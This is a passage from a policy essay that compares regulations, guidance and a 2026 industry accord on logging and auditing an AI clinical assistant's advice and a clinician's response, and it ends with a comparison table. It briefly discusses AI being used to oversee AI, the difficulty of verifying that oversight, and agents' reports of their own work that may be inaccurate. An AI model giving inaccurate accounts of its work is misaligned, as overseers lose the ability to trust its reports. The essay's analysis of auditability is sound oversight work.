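As issued in 2024, the US health department's certification rule 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) required certified health software to let clinicians give feedback on the advice it showed them. The software also had to let selected staff export that feedback together with the advice, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. A clinic could compare this export with the AI assistant's notes.

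But this requirement covered only "evidence-based" advice, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline. It did not cover predictive models that learn from data, which would include the clinic's language model. It also did not require doctors to give feedback, or anyone outside the clinic to hold that feedback. A clinic should check the current text before relying on the rule.

### Guidance on privacy and AI agents

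Data protection regulators have a reason to want less logging, which is privacy. *Using an AI system in production* (2022), a checklist from the French regulator CNIL, asks whether an organisation logs the data, confidence indicators and system version behind an AI system's decisions, and whether somebody could use the log to explain a decision later. It also asks whether the organisation keeps this information for a justified period and limits it to what the explanation needs. It warns that logging should not compromise the privacy of operators or the people whose data the system uses.

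The checklist doesn't cover who keeps the log. It calls for enough information to explain the system's decision, which doesn't include the doctor's reply, so a clinic that followed it narrowly might log why the assistant suggested metformin and leave out her answer. The regulator's concern is still reasonable, since recordings of consultations are far more sensitive than a list of button presses. The clinic can respect it by giving a clear reason for keeping the recordings and by deleting them once the monthly check is finished, unless a dispute has arisen.

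Ghanem and Al-Bander discuss a 2026 British toolkit for managing the risks of AI in the public sector, which recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logging that makes a system auditable. They point out that it doesn't specify how independent the testers should be or how much a log proves.

Researchers have also endorsed auditability. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes. Its companion report on AI agents lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing their risks, separate from human oversight and from tracing an agent's identity. The main report describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document, so vendors and clinics don't have to follow it.

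Bengio and colleagues also give a reason why firm rules may be premature. Some of the practices behind the ten principles are much more mature than others, and responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. They warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify this oversight. They list methods for verifying it as a research priority. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first might therefore satisfy a law that simply required "independent" checking.

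### The White House accord's auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

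These auditors probably won't examine records like the clinic's. Their stated purpose is to monitor the safety of models, whereas a false acceptance is a mistake in a customer's records. Companies that sell software for writing records from conversations or recordings often haven't signed the accord either. Abridge, Axon and Microsoft are examples. Depending on the standards due in January, an auditor might look at how a signatory's own agents report their work to its staff, which would be closer to the problem.

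The accord may also be too loose about what counts as an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and could gain from stricter rules. But the argument about undercutting holds regardless, because accepting a company's own logs costs less than finding a second source to compare them with.

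On Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposed scale, an auditor that the company appoints and pays gets at most 2 out of 3 for who controls the auditor. The grade for evidence could be lower still if the auditor sees only the company's ordinary logs. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. Making it binding wouldn't change either grade unless the rules also covered who appoints the auditors and what evidence they must see.

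### The answers compared

The table gives the answers for a record of advice and of what the person did with it.

| Rule or guidance | Requires a log? | Protects it from change? | Requires a keeper other than the adviser or its owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, but it need not clearly include the person's response | Only through general security against outsiders | No, the vendor and the user each keep the logs they control |
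| FDA rule 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes, of entries, changes and deletions | Yes, earlier versions must remain readable | No, the software records independently of the operator, but the company holds the log |
| SEC rule 17a-4 before the 2022 change | Yes, of records entered and changed | Yes, through write-once storage | No, the outside party only had access |
| SEC rule 17a-4 now | Yes, of changes to records | Yes, through write-once storage or an audit trail | No, and an executive can replace the outside party |
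| Health software rule 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), as issued in 2024 | Partly, software had to accept and export feedback on evidence-based advice | Not in the feedback requirement | No |
| French regulator's checklist | Recommended, within privacy limits | Not covered | No |
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Auditability recommended | Not binding | Not binding |
| White House accord | Voluntary, and aimed at the safety of models | Voluntary | No, the outside auditors check the AI companies |
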